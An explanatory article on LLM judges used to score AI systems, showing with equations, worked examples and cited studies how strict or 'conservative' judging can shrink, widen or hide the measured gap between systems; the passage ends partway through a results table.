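# How conservative LLM judges can hide real differences between AI systems

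## What is an LLM judge, and what makes one conservative?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, answer questions and follow written instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check an output against an answer key, as with essays, summaries, conversations and explanations of code. A judge that also opens files, reads logs or runs tools before scoring is called an evaluation agent.

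Many evaluators tell the judge to be strict because a judge that gives nearly everything 9 out of 10 is of little use. But most evaluations compare systems, often an old version with a new one, and an instruction that lowers the systems' scores can also change the gap between them.

### From prompt to score

The judge model receives a prompt containing the task, the output under evaluation and a rubric, which lists the scoring criteria. The prompt also specifies a scale and a reply format, so that a program can extract the score. Most judges of this type use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges in software engineering. Some evaluators add a reference answer or a list of steps to the prompt, and some average several scores for the same output.

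*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for scoring chatbots. The model must act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't describe the difference between a 6 and an 8, so that standard comes from the judge model and may differ between models.

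Because one score means little, evaluators average over many cases. MT-Bench, the test that Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so every chatbot receives 160 scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's own answers averaged 8.99, the older GPT-3.5's averaged 7.94, and those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, averaged 6.39. The gap between two systems is the difference between their averages, which was 1.05 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

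In pairwise judging, an evaluator instead shows the judge two outputs side by side and asks which is better, allowing a tie. This produces a verdict for each case and a win rate over many cases, but no score for either output. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so sixteen systems make 120 pairs. Scoring each output alone requires fewer judgments, though Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between two systems, and that absolute scores probably shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. The loss was modest in their own data, where GPT-4's separate scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both methods named a winner. Separate scoring did produce more ties, and a judge that uses only a few points of its scale will produce even more.

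### A practice that began in 2023

Before 2023, researchers mostly evaluated generated text by paying people to rate it or by using formulas that count the words it shares with a reference text. In March 2023, the Vicuna team tried GPT-4 as a grader in a blog post, and other groups did similar things at about the same time. Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study that June, comparing GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

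That result did much to justify the practice, but agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters depended on how much the chatbots differed in quality. It rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those far apart. A developer testing a modest improvement is comparing closely matched systems, so the 70% figure is the more relevant one.

Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the period studied, so LLM judges are now more common. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. Adoption in software engineering started later and from a smaller base. The literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software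 Engineering* (2025) found one paper in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in the first eight months of 2025.

### Scoring on several dimensions

A single rating for overall quality combines qualities that can vary separately, such as accuracy and style, so many newer evaluations ask for several scores. One example is AgentWorldBench, whose scoring *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes in detail. The benchmark tests language world models, which are language models that simulate a computer environment. For instance, the model has to predict the text a terminal would print after a command, or the next screen a phone would show after a tap. The benchmark has 2,170 cases in seven domains, and each case includes the real environment's response.

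The judge compares the prediction with the real response and gives five scores from 1 to 5:

- Format: whether the prediction follows the structure of a real response.
- Factuality: whether its stated facts, such as file contents or search results, are correct.
- Consistency: whether it fits with itself and with earlier steps.
- Realism: whether it behaves as the real environment does.
- Quality: whether it is complete without being too long.

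The score for each case is the mean of its five dimension scores, rescaled to 0 to 100, and the overall score is an average over cases and domains. Suppose a prediction receives 5 for Format, 2 for Factuality, 4 for Consistency and 3 for each of the other two. Its mean before rescaling is 3.4, a middling score, even though the response is mostly wrong. Equal weighting lets a high score on an easy dimension offset a low score on a harder one. All three judge models that the Qwen Team tried gave their highest scores to Format and Consistency and their lowest to Factuality.

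Rescaling also makes gaps look larger. The best system on the benchmark, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, scored 58.71, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 58.25. The difference of 0.46 is about a fiftieth of a point on the original five-point scale. A more practical comparison is between the Qwen model's scores before and after its training as a simulator, which were 54.74 and 58.71. That gain is less than a quarter of a point per dimension on the original scale.

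### The judge is more than the model

*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about a feature of Threads, Meta's social network, that lets people ask in plain words for more or less of a topic in their feed. An LLM judge rates whether posts fit the request. The paper treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (which control, among other things, how random the replies are) and the threshold, the score at which an output passes. Naming only the model, as in "GPT-5.2 as the judge", therefore leaves out most of the instrument. Changing any of the parts makes a different instrument, and evidence that the old one worked does not automatically carry over.

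Wang and colleagues apply this to their own results. In a blinded check, human raters confirmed 94.4% of the posts that the judge had labeled relevant. In another experiment, the same judge scored posts from 0 to 1, with a cutoff of 0.8. The human check had not covered that cutoff, so the researchers reported the number of posts that met it and made no claim about what people would have thought. Qwen's instructions for running AgentWorldBench similarly specify a dated model version, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

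How much the choice of judge model matters depends on whether the scores are used to rank systems or to measure the gaps between them. The Qwen Team had three models score the same predictions with the same rubric. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores in every domain and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. The Qwen Team attribute this agreement to the real responses in the prompt, which turn the task into a factual comparison. The result is good evidence that a strict judge can rank systems properly, but rank correlation doesn't measure the gaps between them. Two judges can agree on the order of two systems even if one scores them ten points apart and the other scores them one point apart.

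### Four meanings of "conservative"

A conservative instruction is a prompt that tells the judge to be strict, withhold high scores, or mark down when in doubt. People also use "conservative" for the results of such prompts, and for a decision that has nothing to do with the prompt. An invented example helps distinguish these meanings. An AI agent has repaired a slow web page and written a report on the work. In the report, the agent identifies the right cause and describes a sensible repair, but makes one small mistake in the explanation. It also says that all tests passed but doesn't include the test log. An ordinary judge gives the report 8 out of 10.

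"Conservative" can mean that a judge gives lower scores on average. If the judge takes two points off every score, a report that would have received 8 gets 6, and a weaker report that would have received 5 gets 3. The two reports are still three points apart, so comparing them is as informative as before.

A conservative judge can also leave the top of the scale unused. Suppose the prompt reserves 9 and 10 for flawless work and the judge never goes above 7. A report that deserves an 8 gets a 7, and so does a corrected version that deserves a 9, so the scores don't show the improvement. A weaker report that deserves a 5 still gets a 5. AgentWorldBench's prompts for phone, web and desktop screens contain similar rules. They reserve the top score for predictions that match the main effect of the action and nearly every important detail on the screen, and they require a list of checks before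 the judge gives a 4 or 5. Such rules can hide or reveal differences among good predictions, depending on whether the checks detect real differences in quality.

A third use concerns missing evidence. The judge cannot confirm that the tests passed, and its prompt requires the lower score when in doubt, so it gives the report a 5. With the log attached, it would give the same repair an 8. The three-point difference reflects what the agent documented, not the quality of the repair. Evaluators can also apply this policy when they calculate scores. In one experiment on Dear Algo, Wang and colleagues counted posts without a judgment or a summary as zero. By contrast, AgentWorldBench's terminal prompt instructs the judge to accept any plausible value for details that a simulator could not have determined, such as the version number of a preinstalled program.

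Finally, an evaluator can raise the pass threshold. If the pass mark moves from 7 to 9, the report fails even though the judge still gives it 8. The share of outputs that pass can fall a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many scores lie between the old mark and the new one. Wang and colleagues guarded against this sensitivity to the threshold by repeating their analysis with cutoffs of 0.9 and 1.0.

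"Conservative" has its own meaning in pairwise judging. Judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, so Zheng and colleagues asked for each verdict twice, once in each order. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and treated inconsistent verdicts as ties. They called this the conservative approach.

One sentence in a prompt can have several of these effects at once. For example, "Be strict, and give high scores only when the evidence is complete" may lower the average score, leave the top of the scale unused and penalize missing logs. Someone who sees only lower scores cannot tell which of these happened.

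### Severity, slope, noise and discrimination

Severity, the opposite of leniency, is how far a judge's average score falls below a reference, usually the scores of human raters. The judge that takes two points off everything is two points more severe than the ordinary judge. Human raters also vary in severity, and Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the labels of their six original raters to examine how much this mattered.

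Slope is how many points the judge's score changes when true quality changes by one point. A judge with a slope of one preserves the differences in quality between outputs, however severe it is. Score compression occurs when the slope is below one, so that good and bad outputs receive scores closer together than their quality warrants. A lenient judge can also compress scores, for example by scoring every output between 8 and 9.

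A common way to validate a judge is to correlate its scores with human scores. In the software engineering study, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 for the best method on code translation, which they described as near-human evaluation. Such a correlation shows that the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores. It does not measure the judge's severity or slope, because subtracting two points from every judge score or halving the distances between them would leave the correlation unchanged.

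Noise is variation in the scores that does not come from quality. The same output may get 7 on one run and 8 on the next, or a harmless change of wording may lower its score by a point. Discrimination, the last of the four terms, is how reliably a judge tells better from worse, and it depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. For example, one judge might give two systems average scores of 8 and 7, with scores that vary by two points from run to run. Another might give them 6.2 and 6.0, with scores that vary by only a tenth of a point. The second judge's gap is one-fifth the size, but it is a much more reliable indication of which system is better.

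A severe judge can also be good at telling responses apart. Before choosing a judge for AgentWorldBench, the Qwen Team gave each candidate pairs of responses, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. GPT-5.2, the most severe of the three scorers, had the highest average accuracy, which makes it a reasonable choice for ranking simulators. But we can't tell from its accuracy whether the gap of four points out of 100 between the Qwen model before and after its special training reflects a slight improvement or a substantial one that the scoring has compressed.

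## How can a strict judge make a real improvement look small?

A short equation separates strictness that leaves comparisons intact from strictness that makes an improvement look smaller. Let q be the true quality of an output, on the same scale as the judge's scores, and let s be the score that the judge gives it. Then:

s = a + b·q + e

The offset a is a fixed number of points the judge adds to every score, or subtracts if a is negative. The slope is b, and the noise e averages zero over many cases.

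Suppose an old system's outputs have an average quality of 6 and a new system's have 8, so the true gap, Δ, is 2 points. The judge's expected averages are a + 6b and a + 8b. Subtracting the first from the second removes a and leaves 2b. In general, the expected gap between the judge's average scores is b·Δ.

Suppose two judges are equally severe toward this pair of systems. The first has an offset of −3 and a slope of 1, so it gives them 3 and 5. The second has an offset of 1.2 and a slope of 0.4, so it gives them 3.6 and 4.4. Both judges' scores average 4, three points below the true average of 7, but the first shows the whole improvement of 2 points and the second shows only 0.8. We therefore can't tell how much a judge shrinks the gap just from knowing that it is three points too strict on average.

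Several research groups use models of this kind. *Play Favorites* (2025) regresses judge ratings on reference scores, with a separate offset for the points that a judge adds to its own outputs. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) borrows its model from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests. It treats the system as an examinee, the prompt as a test item with some difficulty, and the judge as a rater with some severity. On this view, if a system drops in the ranking because the evaluators switched to a stricter judge, the measurement has failed, since only noise can change the order of systems when the equation has one offset and one positive slope for all of them.

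A judge or scoring rule can penalize some systems more than others. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a strict rule that depended on the answer's format with an LLM judge's verdict on whether the answer was correct, using twelve models and 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.7% both ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.7 points higher with the judge and rose from tenth place to first, while Flash fell from first to ninth. Although the strict rule was the same for both models, it changed the gap between them by 18.7 points.

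### Judges that only pass or fail

The same algebra covers a judge that gives no scores and simply passes or fails each output. Such a judge has two accuracy rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a fraction p of a system's outputs are good, the judge passes this fraction:

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1)·p

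The first term is the offset and the factor in front of p is the slope. A strict judge that never passes a bad output but fails half of the good ones has a slope of 0.5, so an improvement from 60% good outputs to 70% appears as a rise from 30% to 35%. A lenient judge that passes every good output and half of the bad ones also has a slope of 0.5, and the same improvement appears as a rise from 80% to 85%. In these examples, strictness and leniency both halve the improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge that passes everything gives a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy. Such a judge has a slope of zero.

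Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a less extreme case. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the slope is 0.85, so a true gain of 2 percentage points appears as 1.7, a mild reduction. But suppose the judge's sensitivity is also three points lower on the new version's outputs, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. If 65% of those outputs are good, the judge wrongly fails another 3% of the good ones, which lowers the measured pass rate by 1.95 points. The true gain of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25. Testing more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

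### How strictness shrinks the gap

A strict instruction shrinks the measured improvement when it takes more points from good outputs than from poor ones. Suppose the judge must deduct a point for every claim without attached evidence. The old system writes a thin report worth 6 that contains one such claim, and the new system writes a fuller report worth 8 that contains two. The judge gives them 5 and 6, so the measured improvement is 1 point instead of 2. The next section covers experiments on whether real strict prompts have this effect.

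The bottom of the scale can hide differences even when a judge would otherwise give one more point for each point of real improvement. For example, an old system might produce four outputs worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a new system might improve each by one point. A judge that subtracts 4 from every score but cannot go below 1 gives the old outputs 1, 1, 2 and 4, an average of 2. It gives the new ones 1, 1, 3 and 5, an average of 2.5. The two weakest outputs improved but still score 1, so the gap between the systems shrinks from 1 point to 0.5. This floor effect is worst for weak systems and difficult tasks, where many outputs already score near the bottom.

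Some benchmarks deliberately score unfinished work at the bottom of the scale. *WeaveBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, requires its judge to "fail by default", to credit only what it has verified itself, and to give the lowest scores to agents that tried hard but produced nothing usable. An agent that once made no progress on a task and now completes most of it will score little higher under such a rule.

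Partial credit reveals such progress, but it has its own problems. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), a strict check of the final result gave few runs any credit, while LLM judges using a rubric gave nonzero scores to 725 of 770 runs. The paper warns against treating small or moderate differences in those rubric scores as calibrated differences in scientific quality. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, annotators tried two scoring rules on work at different stages of completion and voted on which was better. The first rule made credit depend on success at the critical steps, while the second took a weighted average of critical and minor steps.

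### Whole points and caps

Rounding does little harm when a test averages many outputs of varied quality. A judge that gives only whole points and always rounds down will score 7.1 and 7.5 alike, so it misses that improvement completely. But five outputs worth 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.8 all receive a 7, and if each improves by 0.4, two of them reach 8 and the average score rises by exactly 0.4. When quality varies by a point or more, some outputs always lie just below a boundary, so the average gain over many cases stays close to the true gain. Rounding down lowers both systems' scores by about half a point compared with rounding to the nearest number, so this offset cancels when they are compared. Rounding is more harmful when outputs cluster between boundaries. It can then hide a gain or exaggerate one, since moving a cluster from 7.9 to 8.1 adds a whole point.

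Coarse scales produce more ties on individual cases. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how often judge models gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred, counting ties as misses. Llama 70B did so for 50.1% of pairs on a scale of 1 to 5 and for 61.2% on a scale of 1 to 10. For InternLM2.5 20B, the share rose from 16.9% to 34.3%.

Caps are a harsher form of strictness because one flaw can outweigh everything else. *UniClawBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents, scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives its judge a list of maximum scores for particular flaws. An answer whose key evidence doesn't connect to its final results can get at most 0.65, and one that lacks only minor logs can get at most 0.85. Suppose that without caps an old answer would get 0.70 and a new one 0.90. If both have the first flaw, both get 0.65 and the gap disappears.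 If both have only the second, they get 0.70 and 0.85, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. But if the old answer has the first flaw and the new one has neither, the scores are 0.65 and 0.90, so the cap exaggerates the improvement by widening the gap to 0.25.

All-or-nothing rules can also make a weak system's improvement look small. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics used in training language models, groups criteria so that a group earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. If success on each criterion is independent, the reward for improving on one is proportional to the probability of meeting all the others. Suppose a system raises its success rate on one of four criteria in a group by 10 percentage points. If each criterion earned a quarter of the credit separately, the group's score would rise by 2.5 points. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it rises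 by only 1.25 points if the system meets each of the other three half the time, but by 10 × 0.8³, or about 5.1 points, if it meets each of them 80% of the time, so the same improvement is easier to see in a stronger system.

### Averaging in dimensions that do not differ

When an overall score averages five dimensions equally, as in AgentWorldBench, a full point gained on one dimension adds only 0.2 to the overall score. This happens with any judge, but a strict one can shrink the gap between two systems further by giving both the same score on a dimension that would otherwise separate them. If the prompt demands complete logs and neither system attaches any, both may receive a 2 for evidence in every case. The evidence dimension then adds nothing to the gap but still makes up a fifth of the overall score's weight.

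*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect. It contains 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances limit what they can do, such as a refugee without papers. A judge scores the replies from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether the person could act on the advice and 0.91 higher on honesty about uncertainty, but 0.09 lower on safety. An equal average of all five dimensions would show a gain of 0.46, about half of the gain in honesty. Iranmanesh and colleagues reported safety separately because it didn't move with the other dimensions, and their weighted overall score, which excludes it, shows a gain of 0.55.

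### When a stricter judge widens the gap

A stricter judge can spread out scores that a lenient judge crowds at the top of the scale. Suppose an old system's outputs should score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a new system's should score 7, 8, 9 and 10. A lenient judge that adds 3 points to each score but cannot go above 10 gives averages of 9.75 and 10, a gap of only 0.25. A stricter judge that subtracts 1 point from each score gives averages of 6.5 and 7.5, which shows the full 1-point improvement.

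In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, some judge models gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to responses that GPT-4 had rejected, which left little room for better responses to score higher. The judges rated most responses as good when they scored each one alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a case where a more lenient judge understated a large decline. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on a medical rubric made its answers four times as long, and they often buried the most important advice. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers on criteria written by physicians, the model's score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 afterward. A judge from the same model family as the one used in training showed a smaller decline. On about a quarter of the criteria, it passed answers from the untrained model that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training,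 that share rose to nearly half, so its leniency helped the worse version more. There is some reason to believe the stricter judge here, because two judge models that saw the medical answers without any rubric both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

A judge can be severe on average and still exaggerate a gap. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) compares code that a decompiler reconstructed from a finished program with the same code after an LLM rewrote it to be more readable. On a scale of 1 to 5 for overall usefulness, a human rater gave the raw code 3.00 and the rewritten code 4.25. The LLM judge gave the same 20 pairs 1.30 and 4.75. Its scores were 0.6 points lower on average, but its gap was 3.45 points, 2.8 times the human's 1.25. The judge scored the raw code 1.70 points lower than the human did and the rewritten code 0.50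 points higher.

If the human scores are correct, this judge has a slope of about 2.8. That is a large assumption, because the scores come from one volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering. Asjad therefore treats the result as a disagreement between the judge and the human rater, with at least one of them wrong about the raw code. But the judge's gap was larger than the rater's on all four dimensions of the rubric, so the disagreement does not come from a single odd question.

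### A smaller gap can be just as easy to detect

If a judge multiplies every score by 0.4, no information is lost, because dividing by 0.4 recovers the original scores. The smaller gap between systems becomes a problem when the noise doesn't shrink with it, because detecting the gap then takes more cases.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, derive a standard formula for the number of times one must run each of two agents to detect a difference between them. It works equally well for the number of cases, if the cases are independent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's scores from case to case, which measures how widely they spread. Evaluators commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a gap when none exists and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula. The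 judge's expected gap is b·Δ, so the number of cases per system is:

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·σ²/(b·Δ)² ≈ 15.7·σ²/(b·Δ)²

The table applies the formula to a true improvement of one point.

| Slope | Judge's expected gap | Standard deviation of scores | Cases per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 221 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 103 |

In the second row, the judge compresses the gap but its scores vary as much as before, so the evaluator needs about six times as many cases to detect it. In the third row, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap, so the smaller gap is just as easy to detect as the original.

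The last row is probably closer to most real judges. Scores vary because outputs differ in quality and because the judge is inconsistent. A lower slope shrinks the variation from quality but not necessarily the judge's noise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9. At a slope of 1, the total standard deviation is 1.5, because variances add. At a slope of 0.4, the quality part falls to 0.48, the noise stays at 0.9, and the total is 1.02. The evaluator then needs 103 cases, almost three times as many as with the uncompressed judge.

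Averaging over dimensions can similarly make an improvement harder to detect. Suppose one dimension improves by a point, four others don't change, and all five vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average improves by only 0.2 points and has a standard deviation of 0.67, so detecting the improvement takes 177 cases, compared with 36 for the single dimension. If all five dimensions rise and fall together from case to case, averaging doesn't reduce the variation at all, and detecting the improvement takes 884 cases.

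Evaluators need fewer cases if they give both systems the same tasks and compare the scores task by task, because a difficult task lowers both scores and much of that variation cancels. If the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the 36 cases in the first row become 18. For pass/fail scores, the number of cases needed depends on how often the systems get different verdicts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this calculation for systems that answer questions about long videos. With 200 questions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between methods of choosing video frames was 8.3 to 10.4 percentage points, depending on the comparison, while published gains are between 1 and 5 points. With 900 questions, the limit was still above 4 points. "No significant difference" in a test of 200 questions is therefore very weak evidence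 that the methods are equally good, and it is even weaker if the judge compresses the gap.

### Is a conservative score a lower bound?

Evaluators sometimes describe a strict judge's scores as a lower bound, because people would probably rate the system higher. For one system's average score, this is true whenever the judge is severe toward that system's outputs. In the equation, the expected score is below true quality when a + (b − 1)·q is negative. If the slope b isn't 1, the sign can depend on q, so the same judge can be severe toward good systems and lenient toward poor ones.

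The expected gap between two systems' scores is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true gap, Δ, only if the judge applies the same offset to both systems and its slope, b, is positive but no greater than 1. The expected gap is then b·Δ, which is never larger than Δ. If the slope is greater than 1, as it may be in Asjad's data, the judge exaggerates the improvement. If the offsets differ, the judge can shrink, exaggerate or reverse the improvement, as in Schultzberg's example. Even when both conditions hold, noise can push the measured gap in a small test above the true one.

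Epidemiologists have a similar rule about errors in classifying people as exposed or unexposed to a hazard. Errors that are equally likely in people with and without the disease usually make the hazard's effect look smaller, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. The guidance notes exceptions, and it treats errors that are more common in one group as a separate type of bias.

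*Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (Selak, Krechel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the claim about one system can turn into a claim about several. It describes an agent that answers questions about value stream maps, which are diagrams of the steps, stocks and flows in making a product. A simulation of the factory produces large amounts of data, and the agent must find the part it needs to answer a question such as which process is the bottleneck. An LLM judge compares the agent's answer with a correct one and scores it from 0 to 1. The paper reports these scores multiplied by 100.

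To choose a judge, Selak and colleagues asked two experts and four models to rate 30 of the agent's responses. The experts' average was 76.67. GPT-4.1 came closest to their individual ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 and an average of 73.33. Because that average is slightly lower, Selak and colleagues write that readers can treat their later results as a "conservative lower bound" on the ratings human experts would give.

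The evidence for this strictness is thin. A difference of 3.33 points over 30 responses totals 100 points, the same as marking one correct answer wrong. The two experts differed from each other by 10.67 points on a typical response. GPT-4.1 also rated some responses higher than the experts' average. Its ratings differed from that average by 7.33 points on a typical response, so for the overall difference to be only 3.33, its overestimates must have contributed about 2 points and its underestimates about 5.3. The bound therefore holds, at best, only on average.

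The bound also may not hold for the systems that the judge scored next. On 47 cases, the agent averaged 57.34 with the small model Ministral 14B, 72.66 with Qwen3-30B, 83.88 with GLM-5 and 85.96 with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4.1 has an offset of 20 and a slope of 0.7. Responses with a true average of 76.67 would then average 73.7, almost exactly what Selak and colleagues observed. But the judge would be lenient toward any system with a true score below 66.7. Ministral's 57.34 would correspond to a true score of about 53, so the lower bound would be too high. The correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule this out, because a correlation doesn't determine the slope.

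The judge scores Claude 2.08 points above GLM-5, the second-best system. If GPT-4.1 takes 3.33 points off both, people would also see a gap of 2.08, so its strictness is no reason to expect a larger one. With the invented slope of 0.7, the true gap would be about 3 points. If the judge takes 5 points off GLM-5 and 2 off Claude, GLM-5 is actually ahead by 0.92. The check on 30 responses can't show which of these is true, because it compares the judge with the experts on the agent's responses as a whole, not separately for each of the four models.

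Noise is a more immediate problem for this comparison. Selak and colleagues ran each system four times, and the standard deviation of the average between runs was 3.92 for GLM-5 and 0.86 for Claude. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is about 2 points, nearly as large as the gap itself. Reliably detecting a gap this size would take about 30 runs of each system, according to the sample-size formula adjusted for the unequal variation.

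## What happens when a judge is told to be strict?

Telling a judge to be strict usually lowers its scores, but the effect on the gap between systems is much less predictable. In one experiment, the same judge and the same stricter prompt shrank the gap on one set of questions and nearly tripled it on another. Most experiments on strictness report how many verdicts were right, or how closely the scores matched those of human raters, but not the gap.

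Direct evidence is especially scarce for evaluation agents that read files and logs and score a simulation on several dimensions. None of these experiments compares the gaps in such an agent's scores under a conservative instruction with those under an ordinary prompt. A conservative evaluation agent could explain why a developer sees a small gap, but these experiments don't show that this is the likely explanation.

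### Strict verdicts of correct or incorrect

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small judge models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. A program determined the correct verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

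The researchers then tested five of the judges with six personas, including Strict and Lenient. A persona is a system prompt that describes what kind of judge to be. For each persona, each judge made 64,824 judgments with one-word verdicts and another 64,824 in which it could reason first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge gained or lost compared with having no persona.

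| Judge | Strict, one word | Strict, with reasoning | Lenient, one word | Lenient, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.25 | +0.09 | −0.22 | −1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −5.36 | −10.20 | −2.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.46 | −0.10 | +2.15 | −0.02 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −1.36 | −11.91 | −1.29 | −1.10 |

The Strict persona hardly affected the two largest judges. It hurt Phi-4-mini most, lowering its accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70% when the model reasoned before giving its verdict. Laddha and colleagues explain that the persona pushed the model to second-guess correct answers. Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts improved under the Strict persona, but they also improved under every other persona, and more under Lenient than Strict. Strictness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

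Accuracy combines wrong passes and wrong fails, so it doesn't determine how the measured gap between two systems changes. The slope formula for pass/fail judges gives a rough estimate of that change. Suppose 80% of the solutions are correct, and all of Phi-4-mini's additional errors are correct solutions that it now fails. Its sensitivity then falls by 11.91/0.8, or about 15 percentage points, and its slope falls by about 0.15. If a new system's share of correct answers were 10 percentage points higher than an old one's, the strict judge would show an improvement about 1.5 points smaller than the ordinary judge would.

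The stability of the best judges may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. A judge that can see the reference answer has little room to be strict or lenient about whether a final answer matches it. It has much more room when it scores the clarity or usefulness of a report from 1 to 10.

A stricter judge can also lower every system's pass rate without changing the gap between them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges checked 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, again with access to the correct answer. The shortest prompt gave only a minimal instruction, while the longest added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and examples.

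The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the choice of prompt made little difference to their accuracy. But the "leniency rate" fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

This change is smaller than it sounds because Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes, and the judges made few errors. An accuracy of 96.5% means 21 errors in 600 answers. If accuracy is the same with both prompts, the shortest prompt leads to about 17 wrong passes and 4 wrong fails, and the longest leads to about 11 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails. The judge therefore passes about 12 fewer answers with the longest prompt, which lowers the pass rate by 2 percentage points.

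The longer prompt's effect on the gap between systems depends on how many answers were actually correct. If half were, the prompt lowers sensitivity by 2 points and raises specificity by 2 points, so the slope stays at 0.93 and every system's pass rate falls by the same 2 points. This kind of strictness is harmless to the gap because it changes only the offset.

The experiment has two limitations as a test of strictness. It varied the amount of detail in the prompt, so we can't tell whether the rules, the examples or the reasoning steps made the judges stricter. Also, when at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers treated that verdict as the truth, so the experiment doesn't count errors that nearly all the judges shared.

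### The same rubric can shrink a gap or widen it

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts for scoring answers from 1 to 10. The minimal prompt asked only for a score. The detailed one listed criteria and told the judge to reason step by step before scoring. The researchers used both prompts to score answers to three sets of questions. The answers came from five versions of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on different data.

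With GPT-4o as the judge, the detailed prompt lowered the average score in all 15 comparisons, by 0.21 to 0.98 points. With JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to score answers, the averages moved by at most 0.22 points, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Two of the five versions make a useful test because there was reason to expect one to be better. Gao and colleagues trained one on 50 clean answers and the other on 50 answers to the same questions, but with features added that might sway a judge, such as padding or appeals to authority. The table shows how far ahead GPT-4o placed the version trained on clean answers.

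| Question set | Gap with minimal prompt | Gap with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| JudgeLM validation set (open-ended tasks) | 0.40 | 1.17 |

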